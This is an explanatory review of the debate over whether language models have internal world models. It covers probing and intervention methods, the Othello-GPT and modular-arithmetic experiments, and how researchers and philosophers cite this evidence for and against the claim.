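# Do language models have world models? The papers cited as evidence and how they were received

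## What the claim means and what would count as evidence

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers feed it writing cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its parameters so that, given the tokens so far, it assigns a high probability to the one that comes next. Nobody tells the network what the words refer to. Some researchers nevertheless think the network develops a world model through this training. A world model is an internal representation that mirrors the structure of some domain, such as a game board or the events of a story, and that the network uses to produce its output. Others think the network has only learned which tokens tend to occur together.

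Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each list separately. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last token's final list. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and researchers look for a world model in them. Activations change with every input, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training.

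A network trained to predict the next token can also compute features that this prediction does not require. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes two ways this happens. First, later positions can draw on earlier ones, so training rewards an activation that only becomes useful several tokens later. Second, a transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation that helps at one point in a sequence also runs where it does not help. Blocking both routes in two toy tasks made these features much harder to read from the activations. Whether next-token training has produced such features in a given model is an empirical question.

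### Surface statistics or a world model

Kenneth Li set out the dispute in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). By surface statistics he meant a long list of correlations among symbols, learned without any model of the process that generated them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, describes the two camps in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict the next word learns a compressed, usable representation of the world behind the text. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, attribute these systems' success to approximate retrieval from a huge memorized store. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

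A middle position is that the network learns heuristics, which are local rules that are usually right but cover only part of the problem. Mitchell's example is a network that classified skin lesions. Photographs of malignant lesions more often had a ruler in them, so the network learned to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy. This goes beyond memorizing photographs because the rule works on new ones, but the rule doesn't use any features of the lesion itself.

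A world model learned from data is also a product of statistics, so the word "statistics" can mislead here. In a game like Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so any good predictor of legal moves has picked up regularities that depend on the board. People disagree about whether the computation from input to output passes through something that corresponds to the board. Good performance cannot settle this, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and few people would call that a model of the game. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-4, which could write working text games about unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4's success is only tentative evidence that it represents how the objects in the game interact. Better evidence would have to come from its activations,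 which outsiders cannot inspect because OpenAI has not released the model's weights.

### Look-up table, map, orrery, simulator

People disagree partly because they mean different things by "world model". In reinforcement learning, for instance, a world model is a system that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Many papers in this debate test only for a representation of the current state.

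Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, treats being a model as a matter of degree and grades models by the questions people can use them to answer. His examples all come from the solar system. The lowest grade is a look-up table, which holds answers only to a fixed list of questions. A map is much better, because a person can use the same one to work out which planet is nearest the sun, or how many Earths would fit into Jupiter's red spot, without anyone having written those answers down. But a map doesn't show where the planets will be in three weeks.

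An orrery is a mechanical model of the planets that shows when the next eclipse will occur when you turn its crank. The orbits are built into the gears, so it cannot show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, or if the sun were five per cent heavier. A simulator that computes the gravitational forces can also show what would happen in those cases, but it needs much more computation, and each question takes much more work to set up.

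In his August 2024 talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries when they generate text in the ordinary way. He thought they might move higher with tools or with space to write out intermediate steps, which leading models now routinely have. One reason for this placement was that editing one stored fact can leave related ones unchanged. Researchers can change a model's activations so that it names Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple, but the model's representation of Google does not change to match. Andreas compared this to cutting a piece out of a map and pasting it somewhere else.

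*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* applies the scale similarly. Mitchell counts the spatial layouts found in word representations as map-like, and a model's tracking of who did what in a story as closer to an orrery. She knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulation. She also raises a difficulty with the comparison. Maps and orreries are tools that someone has to use, but a network has no separate user inside it, so a researcher who finds a map there still has to find out what in the network uses it.

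### A definition that experiments can check

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) tried to replace informal talk of world models with testable conditions. Their running example is a 2017 network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased.

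| Symbol | What it stands for | In the Amazon example |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world behind the data | reviewers and their feelings |
| α : W → X | the process that turns the world into data | writing and collecting reviews |
| X | the network's input | the text of a review |
| f₁ : X → Z | the first part of the network's computation | the calculations up to the neurons |
| Z | the activations | the values of all the neurons |
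| f₂ : Z → Y | the rest of the computation | the final calculations |
| Y | the output | the next character |
| M | the proposed world model | the writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ : W → M | a simple description of the world | a person labelling the sentiment |
| g : Z → M | a simple way of reading M from the activations | taking the value of one neuron |

The activations Z contain a world model M if φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α. Here φ₁ describes the world directly, α produces a text from the world, f₁ runs the network on that text up to the activations Z, and g reads M from Z. The equation requires the direct description to match what g reads from the activations. The researcher must restrict φ₁ and g in advance to classes of simple functions. Otherwise every network would meet the definition, since one could choose any g and define M as its output. In practice, g is often linear, meaning a weighted sum of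 activations, and φ₁ is often a description that a person can understand and apply.

Several further conditions separate interesting cases from trivial ones:

- The world model is *learned* if no function h : X → M, from a class as simple as the one allowed for g, satisfies h = g ∘ f₁. In words, you cannot read M from the raw input just as easily.
- It is *emergent* if no comparably simple h : Y → M satisfies h ∘ f₂ = g. This excludes cases where the task itself demands M. Finding sentiment inside a network trained to label sentiment would be no surprise.
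- It is *causal* if, for some varying aspect A of the output, there are functions h : Y → A and φ₂ : M → A with h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g. Knowing M is then enough to predict that aspect of what the network does. If M determines the entire output, so that φ₂ ∘ g = f₂ for some φ₂ : M → Y, the model is causally *complete*.
- It is *local* if the equations hold only for some part W′ of the world.

The "learned" condition is hard to meet because a network's input may already contain the model. Counts of which words occur near each other, for example, contain a rough linear model of gender and of the relation between countries and capitals. A network that is given this information and later found to contain it may only have passed it along. The paper's other example comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Suppose a system has n dimensions and you record a single number from it at each time step.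 Under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings contains a faithful image of the whole system before any network has processed the data.

The causal condition also needs care, because its equation could hold by coincidence on ordinary inputs. This would happen if the part of the activations that encodes M varied together with another part that the model actually uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore suggest checking the equation on activations that no ordinary input would produce.

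Real networks satisfy these equations only approximately. The paper treats an approximate fit as evidence for a world model that explains part of the behaviour, with heuristics perhaps explaining the rest. It describes as doubtful the prospect of finding a causally complete world model in ChatGPT, and suggests that local ones may be the most a general-purpose system can offer. Its definition also covers only the state of the world, not how actions change it. A network could therefore meet all of these conditions without being able to simulate the effects of actions, so a sceptic who requires a simulator could accept the result and still doubt that the network has a world model.

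### Three different claims

People who say that language models have world models may be making any of three claims. The narrowest is that a small network, trained from scratch on one domain, represents that domain. A broader one is that a language model pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text represents some facts or situations. The broadest is that a pretrained language model has a general model of the world that it can use for many kinds of questions.

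Results from small networks rule out one argument against the general claim. If even one network trained only on sequences comes to represent the process behind them, then next-token prediction does not in principle prevent this. But it is hard to generalize from such a network to ChatGPT. A small network may see millions of examples from a single process with fixed rules, and the researcher knows exactly what a correct representation would contain, which in Othello is the state of 64 squares, each black, white or empty. Ordinary text comes from countless processes at once, and nobody can write down the full state of the world it describes.

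The evidence from narrow domains is mixed. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reviews work on games, city streets and planetary motion, and concludes that perfect prediction in such domains does not imply a perfect internal model. Andreas wrote in 2024 that pretrained models sometimes produce rudimentary representations of situations for some tasks. That supports the claim about some facts and situations, but *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the second half of Mitchell's essay, finds no strong evidence yet for the general claim.

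### How a probe works

Most of the evidence comes from probes. A probe is a small, separate model trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method. The researcher freezes a trained network's parameters and picks a property to look for, such as whether a given word is a noun. The researcher then runs the network on inputs for which the right answer is already known and records the activations at some layer. The probe trains on pairs of activations and answers, and is then tested on inputs it did not see in training. Its score is usually the share of answers it gets right or, for quantities like latitude, R², the share of the variation it accounts for.

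Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8 per cent is high or low, which can't be judged without a baseline. Always guessing the most common answer may do nearly as well. So may a probe on a network with random parameters, because random activations still carry a good deal of information about the input. In one of Andreas's experiments, a probe for the contents of beakers after a series of pourings was right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for assuming that nothing ever changed.

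A low score is not conclusive either. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the consensus view that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable where the researcher looked.

### When the probe does the work

If a network's activations merely preserve the input in compressed form, a probe with enough capacity and training data can recover the input and compute the property from it. The probe's success is then not evidence that the network itself computed the property. Mitchell raised this worry about the first probes of a network trained on Othello moves.

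*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorization. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo could correspond to these tags, so a probe could only get them right by memorizing them. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second was much better at memorizing, so its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was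 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the second probe's selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build one for a whole sentence.

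A simple probe tests whether the network has put information into a form that later layers could easily use. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 against preferring simple probes, because the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. They have a point if the goal is to estimate that amount. But activations can never hold more information about a property than the input does, and in a game the input already determines the whole board, so asking whether the information is present would tell us very little.

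An extreme case of a powerful probe is a second language model that describes the first model's activations in plain English. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared two such methods with a model that saw only the original text. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, tested on a Llama 3 model, the better method averaged 0.64, the same as the text-only model, and the other averaged 0.38.

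### When the network ignores what the probe finds

Even when a probe reads information that is really in the activations, the network may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained networks on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still read the property from the activations. Other researchers found that probes could read parts of speech from a language model with high accuracy, but that removing this information did not necessarily make the model's predictions much worse.

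The remedy is an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as it should if the model uses the supposed representation. When Radford and colleagues fixed the value of their sentiment neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones.

Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient explains the logic with a story about a crow. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves of its own. Later, one of the friends finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current board. Finding the seeds is analogous to a successful probe. The friend then rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only on the rearranged board. The friend now has good reason to think that the crow was using the seeds.

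A successful intervention shows that the representation affects some aspect of the output. It does not show how much of the network's behaviour depends on that representation, or whether heuristics also contribute. If researchers remove information about a property and performance holds up, the network did not need that information, but a drop in performance is harder to interpret because the removal may have damaged something else.

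### What the input gives away

Before any intervention, a researcher can measure how well the input alone predicts the answer by training a predictor on some simple features of the input, such as short runs of letters, without using the network's activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this predictor's score the floor. A probe score at or below the floor does not show that the network computed anything. Only a score in the headroom, the range between the floor and the best possible score, can show that it did.

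The same raw score can mean different things depending on the floor. In scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, Garg's probes scored 0.81 on one dataset, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where the floor was 0.13. Measured against the headroom, the two results were nearly equal, at 57 and 52 per cent.

Comparing a probe with a predictor that sees only the wording can also strengthen a claim. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent whether a statement is true. For statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, a wording-only predictor was right 97 to 99 per cent of the time, so a probe trained and tested on those statements is weak evidence for the claim. But when Garg trained the same kind of predictor on the number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translation, it scored 49 per cent, about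 chance, while the published probes reached 97 per cent. The wording therefore cannot explain the probes' accuracy on the translation statements.

The floor depends on which input features the researcher picks, and a better choice could raise it. The floor also doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe reads, so Garg proposes using floors alongside interventions.

### The objection from similar examples

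One objection raised against almost every result in this debate is that the network may be succeeding because the test resembles something it has already seen or contains its own answer. A test that addresses one form of this objection may not address the others.

The simplest memorization explanation is that the network saw the same sequence during training and is repeating it. Researchers can guard against this by using a domain with far too many sequences to memorize, or by withholding part of the domain from training. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls it implausible that the Othello network works as a look-up table, because the network still made legal moves when its training data had left out a quarter of the game tree. This check is much harder with pretrained language models, since outsiders often do not know what was in the training data.

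A new sequence can still lead to a familiar situation. Two games can reach the same board through different orders of moves, and two taxi trips can pass through the same junction. A network that had stored what to do in each familiar situation could therefore pass the first test, which withholds only sequences. A stricter experiment withholds the situations themselves, or uses an intervention to create one that no sequence could produce. But even an impossible board may consist of familiar rows, and local rules about rows might be enough to handle it.

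The last form needs no memory of earlier examples, because the answer is already in the input. In the beaker experiment, if the activations for each beaker only record whether the text included an instruction to empty it, a linear probe can often identify the beaker's contents correctly without the network having tracked any liquid from one beaker to another. Andreas accepts that this accounts for much of the result in that experiment. The word-based rules that he and his colleagues tried came close to the probe's accuracy, but none matched it.

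## Which papers do people cite when they make or deny the claim?

Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello, seems to be the most cited experiment in this debate. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell calls two studies of this network perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models have world models, though this is her impression rather than a citation count.

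The texts compared below are hand-picked, so they can't replace a count either. They are public statements by well-known researchers, a review for readers outside the AI laboratories, four philosophy papers that argue the question in detail, and several denials. For most of the sceptics, the comparison uses short passages that other writers quote or summarize, so these sceptics may well cite studies elsewhere.

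### What researchers thought in 2022

The survey in which language researchers split almost evenly dates from spring 2022, before ChatGPT and before the first Othello-GPT paper, which appeared that October. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) reports that the survey had 480 respondents. About 51 per cent of them agreed that solving some important problems in language technology would require strong built-in structure designed by experts, such as a universal grammar.

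The statement that divided them was weak, because it only concerned what some models *could* do given enough data and computing power. A researcher could agree with it and still think that no model of the time had a world model. The result also predates most of the evidence that people argue about today.

### People who say that language models have world models

Ilya Sutskever made the general claim in March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. They recorded it the day after GPT-4 launched, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he grants that a network predicting the next word may look as if it only learns statistical correlations. But he argues that to compress those correlations really well, the network has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text,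 and that the text is a projection of the world. He mentions no experiment in this passage.

Training a model to predict text better also makes it better at compressing text. If the model gives the next token a probability p, an encoder that uses the model needs about −log₂ p bits to store that token. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten.

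People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. The writer Ted Chiang compared a language model to a blurry JPEG of all the text on the web. He thought compression explained why the output looks new, without giving the model any ability to reason or understand. The philosopher Cameron Yetman replies in *Representation in large language models* that compressing input into a useful form is one way of acquiring representations. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss the more careful doubt that correlation alone doesn't make a variable a representation, even though efficient compression requires some of a network's internal variables to correlate with variables in the process behind the data. Sutskever's argument also leaves open how good the predictions must be before a network can no longer make them with heuristics alone.

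In a letter to readers, *Does AI Understand the World?*, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain team, cites the Othello-GPT experiment as a compelling demonstration that language models build world models. He writes that he has little doubt that models trained on human text build them too. He says there is no agreed scientific test for understanding, but he is comfortable saying that language models understand the world to some extent.

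Ng's letter describes the probing half of the study, in which the network's activations appeared to represent the board. It leaves out the interventions, which are the stronger evidence, and mentions no criticism of the study. To extend the claim from Othello to ordinary text, Ng cites the ability of a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English to follow them in other languages. This is good evidence that the model connects sentences with the same meaning across languages, but weaker evidence for a world model, because a model could learn which sentences correspond without representing the situations they describe.

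Like Ng, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah was impressed by the first Othello study, according to Mitchell. But being impressed by the study does not commit anyone to a claim about ChatGPT.

Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, makes a more cautious claim and cites much more evidence for it. He writes that language models develop internal representations of the world to some extent, but do so "only weakly and sporadically". He expects this to become more robust as models grow, because the evidence was clearest in the largest and most recent ones. His evidence falls under seven headings:

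- Models' internal representations of colour words mirror facts about human colour perception.
- Models infer what the author of a document knows or believes, and use this to predict how the document continues.
- Models represent the properties and locations of objects in stories, and use similar representations for real geography.
- Models can sometimes give instructions for drawing novel objects. A version of GPT-4 trained without images wrote code that drew a unicorn.
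- Models trained on lists of board-game moves represent the board.
- Models can tell common misconceptions from facts, and often have well-calibrated internal estimates of how likely a claim is to be true.
- Models pass many tests of common sense, including some whose designers tried to remove every clue in the wording.

Only the board-game evidence comes from a small network trained on a single domain. The rest mostly concerns pretrained language models, which are the kind of system in question, but it is uneven. The unicorn and the common-sense tests show what a model can write but not how it works internally, and Bowman warns that the unicorn may be cherry-picked. Elsewhere in the paper, he also warns that techniques that first seem to explain a model's behaviour often turn out to be severely misleading.

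### Philosophers who cite Othello-GPT

Four philosophy papers published between 2024 and 2026 rely on Othello-GPT to support different conclusions. Freeborn (2026) draws the narrowest conclusion in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, which is that the Othello network understands the state of the board. Freeborn says that a system understands a property of a domain if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities there, stable conventions connect that model to the domain, and the model supports reliable predictions.

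Freeborn deliberately does not extend the analysis to large language models. These models raise two questions that people often treat as one: whether a model understands human language, and whether understanding language gives it an understanding of the world. Each question needs its own evidence. Othello-GPT does not separate them, because its "language" consists of the names of squares, and the rules of the game determine exactly one board from any list of those names.

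In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner treat the Othello studies as tentative evidence for world models "at least in toy domains". As evidence from actual language models, they cite the beaker experiment by Andreas and his colleagues, which used pretrained models, but they describe its domain as narrow too. They conclude that the evidence for world models in most existing language models was limited.

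Yetman argues that language models at least sometimes process information through representations, rather than only looking up memorized patterns. This is easy to mistake for the claim that they have world models. Yetman counts an internal state as representing a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The feature can belong to the world or only to the text, so a model that represented only grammar could meet these conditions. Yetman stays neutral about which kind of feature language models represent.

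Besides Othello-GPT, Yetman cites a 2022 study by Patel and Pavlick that tested a pretrained GPT model on colours. They gave the model 60 examples pairing a colour's numerical code with its name, all from one part of the spectrum. They then asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the pairings, the figure was 13 per cent.

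The model might have memorized the codes of common colours from the web. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour space, so that nearly every code went with a different name but the distances and directions between colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, scoring 36 per cent under a rule that accepted only the exact name. A memorized list of codes cannot explain this. However, the codes are coordinates, so the prompt already showed how they relate to one another. The model still had to supply knowledge of how the colours behind the names relate, and the result is evidence that it had some of that knowledge.

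Beckmann and Queloz draw on the widest range of experiments. They distinguish three kinds of understanding: having concepts, knowing facts about the state of the world, and grasping the principles that connect facts. For concepts, their main evidence comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Templeton and colleagues searched its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to images of it, and only that bridge produced the strongest responses. When Templeton and colleagues set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

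That experiment includes an intervention on a pretrained model, so it fits the claim that such models represent some things in the world. However, it concerns a single object and is little evidence of whether the model can follow a situation as it changes. Beckmann and Queloz cite Othello-GPT on that question. They compare it to the fruit fly in biology and warn against extrapolating from it, because Othello is a small, closed game with nothing hidden or random. They also report later findings that the network relies partly on heuristics, and they describe language models in general as a mix of mechanisms that vary widely in quality.

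### People who deny it

In one of the best-known and shortest denials, reported in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, however long it trains. This is a prediction about human-level intelligence, and a language model could fall short of that while still having a good model of many things. LeCun and Browning could therefore accept every result about Othello without changing their minds.

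Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model would have to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs to reply coherently to new input. A year later Bender and other colleagues described a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together forms from its training data, and said it lacks a model of the world. Yetman points out that "stitching together" could mean only that the model chooses words according to how they are distributed in text, a description of the task that everyone accepts. It could also mean that the model does this by drawing on a stored table, a claim about the mechanism that experiments can test.

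Yetman counts Gary Marcus among the critics who think that no amount of success on cognitive tasks would show that a language model has cognitive abilities, because of how the model achieves that success. These critics have no reason to be persuaded by Bowman's common-sense tests, but evidence about the mechanism would at least address their objection.

Subbarao Kambhampati's version is harder to refute with such evidence because he says that language models perform *approximate* retrieval, so he can accept that they handle inputs that weren't in their training data. Yetman illustrates the idea with an imaginary translation program that stores each English word as a set of letter pairs, along with its French translation. "Kitten" is stored as *ki*, *it*, *tt*, *te* and *en*, with the translation *chaton*. The word "kitty" isn't stored, but three of its four letter pairs match "kitten" and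 none match "cat", so the program outputs *chaton*.

Yetman replies that the stored sets are themselves representations, so approximate retrieval is one way of processing information through representations. That seems right, but it doesn't support the claim that language models have world models, and Kambhampati could accept it in full while still denying that claim. The program represents spelling but not cats, and it would fail on an unfamiliar word for a kitten that was spelled differently.

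Of the sceptics here, Mitchell engages most closely with the experiments. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she cites both the Othello studies and a 2024 report that the Othello network had learned a "bag of heuristics". Some of her evidence against world models therefore comes from the same small network that Ng cites as evidence for them.

### The claims and the evidence side by side

In the table, "small network", "some facts" and "general model" stand for the three claims distinguished earlier, from narrowest to broadest. A dash means the quoted or summarized passage names no study.

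| Who and when | Claim | Scope | Study cited | What it tested | Criticism mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, 2023 | Predicting text well teaches a network a model of the world | General model | – | – | No |
| Ng, undated | Language models understand the world to some extent | General model | Othello-GPT | Small network, one game | No |
| Bowman, 2023 | Models represent the outside world weakly and sporadically | Some facts | More than a dozen works | Mostly pretrained models | Yes, of methods in general |
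| Millière and Buckner, 2024 | World models are tentatively shown in toy domains | Small network | Othello-GPT; beaker experiment | Small network; pretrained models in narrow domains | Yes |
| Yetman, 2025 | Models sometimes use representations, of text or of the world | Some facts, if the representations concern the world | Othello-GPT; colour study | Small network; pretrained model | Yes, with replies |
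| Beckmann and Queloz, 2025 | Models have structures comparable to parts of human understanding | Some facts | Golden Gate Bridge feature; Othello-GPT | Pretrained model; small network | Yes, including heuristics |
| Freeborn, 2026 | Deep learning systems often understand their domains, in fragments | Small network | Othello-GPT; Freeborn's own networks | Small networks | Yes, including shortcuts |
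| LeCun and Browning, in Mitchell | Training on language alone will never approach human intelligence | Denies something broader than a general model | – | – | No |
| Bender and colleagues, 2021, in Yetman | Models stitch together forms and lack a model of the world | Denies a general model | – | – | No |
| Kambhampati, 2024, in Yetman | Models retrieve approximately | Denies a general model | – | – | No |
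| Mitchell, undated | There is no strong evidence yet | Doubts a general model | Othello-GPT; heuristics report | Small network | Yes |

The texts that make the broadest claims cite the least evidence. Sutskever and LeCun disagree about almost everything here, but both argue from the nature of training on text. Bowman cites the most studies and claims much less than Sutskever. The mismatch between claim and evidence is clearest in Ng, who relies on an experiment with a network that has never processed an English sentence.

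The mismatch is easy to overlook because people disagree about what to call the network. Beckmann and Queloz call Othello-GPT a language model and present it as an example of a large language model tracking a changing world. Millière and Buckner say it is not, properly speaking, a language model. It has the architecture of one, and its developers trained it to predict the next token, but the training data contained no human language. Anyone who calls it a large language model can present a result about Othello as a result about large language models without further argument.

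Sceptics can make the same kind of leap. The "bag of heuristics" report is also about Othello-GPT, so by itself it is no better evidence about ChatGPT than the studies it complicates. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Yetman discusses, provide more direct evidence for doubt. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, to separate true statements from false ones. The probes worked on ordinary statements, but their accuracy collapsed on negated versions of them, in some cases to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found something that correlated with truth in the training examples. This result counts against only one claim about what LLaMA represents.

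### What a small network can prove

Someone who cites Othello-GPT can say they mean it as an existence proof, a single case showing that next-token prediction can produce a world model, and not as direct evidence about ChatGPT. An existence proof counters the claim that a network trained on sequences can only memorize them, which Bender and Koller came close to making. It doesn't counter Kambhampati, whose claim is about what existing language models do.

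A network trained on arithmetic is an even cleaner existence proof, because researchers worked out its method as well as what it represents. Beckmann and Queloz discuss it at length, as does Freeborn. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained the network, a one-layer transformer, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. They showed it part of the table of 113² = 12,769 sums and kept the rest for testing.

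The network soon got every training sum right and did badly on the others, as one would expect from memorization. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums shot up to nearly 100 per cent. Nanda and colleagues then examined its parameters and found that it had learned to do addition by rotating around a circle:

1. The network gives each number n the angle 2πkn/113, where k sets how many times the full range of numbers wraps around the circle. It stores the sine and cosine of that angle.
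2. It combines the angles x and y of the two numbers using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The remainder takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the start.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is the correct remainder.
4. It adds up the scores for five values of k. With k = 1 the peak is so broad that 12 and 14 score almost as well as 13. Larger values of k give sharper peaks but also more of them, and only the correct answer scores highly for all five.

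This experiment is a good answer to the objection from similar examples because, as Freeborn notes, the unseen sums do not resemble the training sums in any way that would help a network that had only memorized. Freeborn repeated the experiment with a two-layer transformer trained on 60 per cent of the sums and saw the same late jump in accuracy.

But the network learned the rule only under certain conditions. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that favours simple solutions. Freeborn reports that without it, the network keeps memorizing indefinitely. So a network of the same design, trained on the same task, may learn either the rule or a table of answers depending on one training setting. Showing that one network learned a rule doesn't establish whether another model did the same or memorized answers.

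Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5, a commercial language model, adds 36 and 59, as Beckmann and Queloz describe. One mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92, another works out that it ends in 95, and a third that it ends in 5. Together they produce 95. Like the small network, Claude combines several partial calculations, some of which work with remainders. But it lacks the most impressive part of the small network's solution, a single compact rule that covers every sum. A 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues likewise found that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics.

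Millière and Buckner explain why the step from Othello to ordinary text may be harder still. Othello-GPT presumably learned to represent the board because, beyond a certain accuracy, it could not improve its predictions without doing so. Networks tend to rely on shortcuts until shortcuts stop helping. A language model could learn a model of the real world in the same way only if its text contained enough information about the relevant part of the world and the pressure to predict better were strong enough to push it past its shortcuts. An Othello transcript always contains enough information about the board, but ordinary text leaves out a great deal that its readers already know.

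According to Beckmann and Queloz, Yuan and Søgaard found in 2025 that several newer and larger language models learned similar representations of the board when retrained on Othello. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on the design of one small network. But these models also learned the board from lists of moves, so the finding does not show that ordinary text would have the same effect.

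Small networks can also show the opposite, that a network can predict well without the model an astronomer would want. Freeborn trained a network on a set of Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations of Mars, including 12 of the planet's positions in the sky. One version learned how longitude and latitude change with the date. It reproduced the recorded positions and captured some real regularities, such as how often Mars and Earth line up with the sun, but nobody could read the shape of the orbit from it. A second version estimated how elongated the orbit is at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093, but only because Freeborn had built an elliptical orbit into it. With so few observations, this is more of an illustration than a test.

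The remaining disagreement is about scale. Bowman expected larger models to represent the world more robustly. But larger models also have more room for memorized text and special-purpose rules, and Yetman cites a 2024 study by Kiyomaru and colleagues in which larger language models memorized more. One model can show both tendencies. Beckmann and Queloz report that Merullo and colleagues separated parameters that matter for a wide range of inputs from those that matter only for a few. Removing the second group made the model much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a supplied passage.

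## A network trained on Othello moves

Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of chess moves and reported in 2021 that it usually made legal moves and seemed to keep track of the position. They did not examine how it represented the board internally. Li, Hopkins and colleagues investigated that question in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) using Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still far too many possible games for a network to memorize. Ng cites this experiment, and it impressed Olah.

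In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Black can open with C5, for example, because this traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5. The other openings are D6, E3 and F4. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

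A list of moves shows directly which squares are full, but the colours of the discs depend on the order of play. In both the game C5, C6, E3, C4 and the game C5, C4, E3, C6, Black plays C5 and E3 while White plays C4 and C6, but D5 ends up white in the first game and black in the second.

### Learning to make legal moves

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer network with the same design as OpenAI's early GPT models. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are occupied at the start. The tokens begin with random numerical values, so they don't indicate that C5 is next to D5. Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, by contrast, have the board and the rules built in.

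Li and colleagues trained one version on about 112,000 championship games between human players and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. In the random games, good moves are no more likely than bad ones, so predicting the next move well depends mostly on working out which moves are legal.

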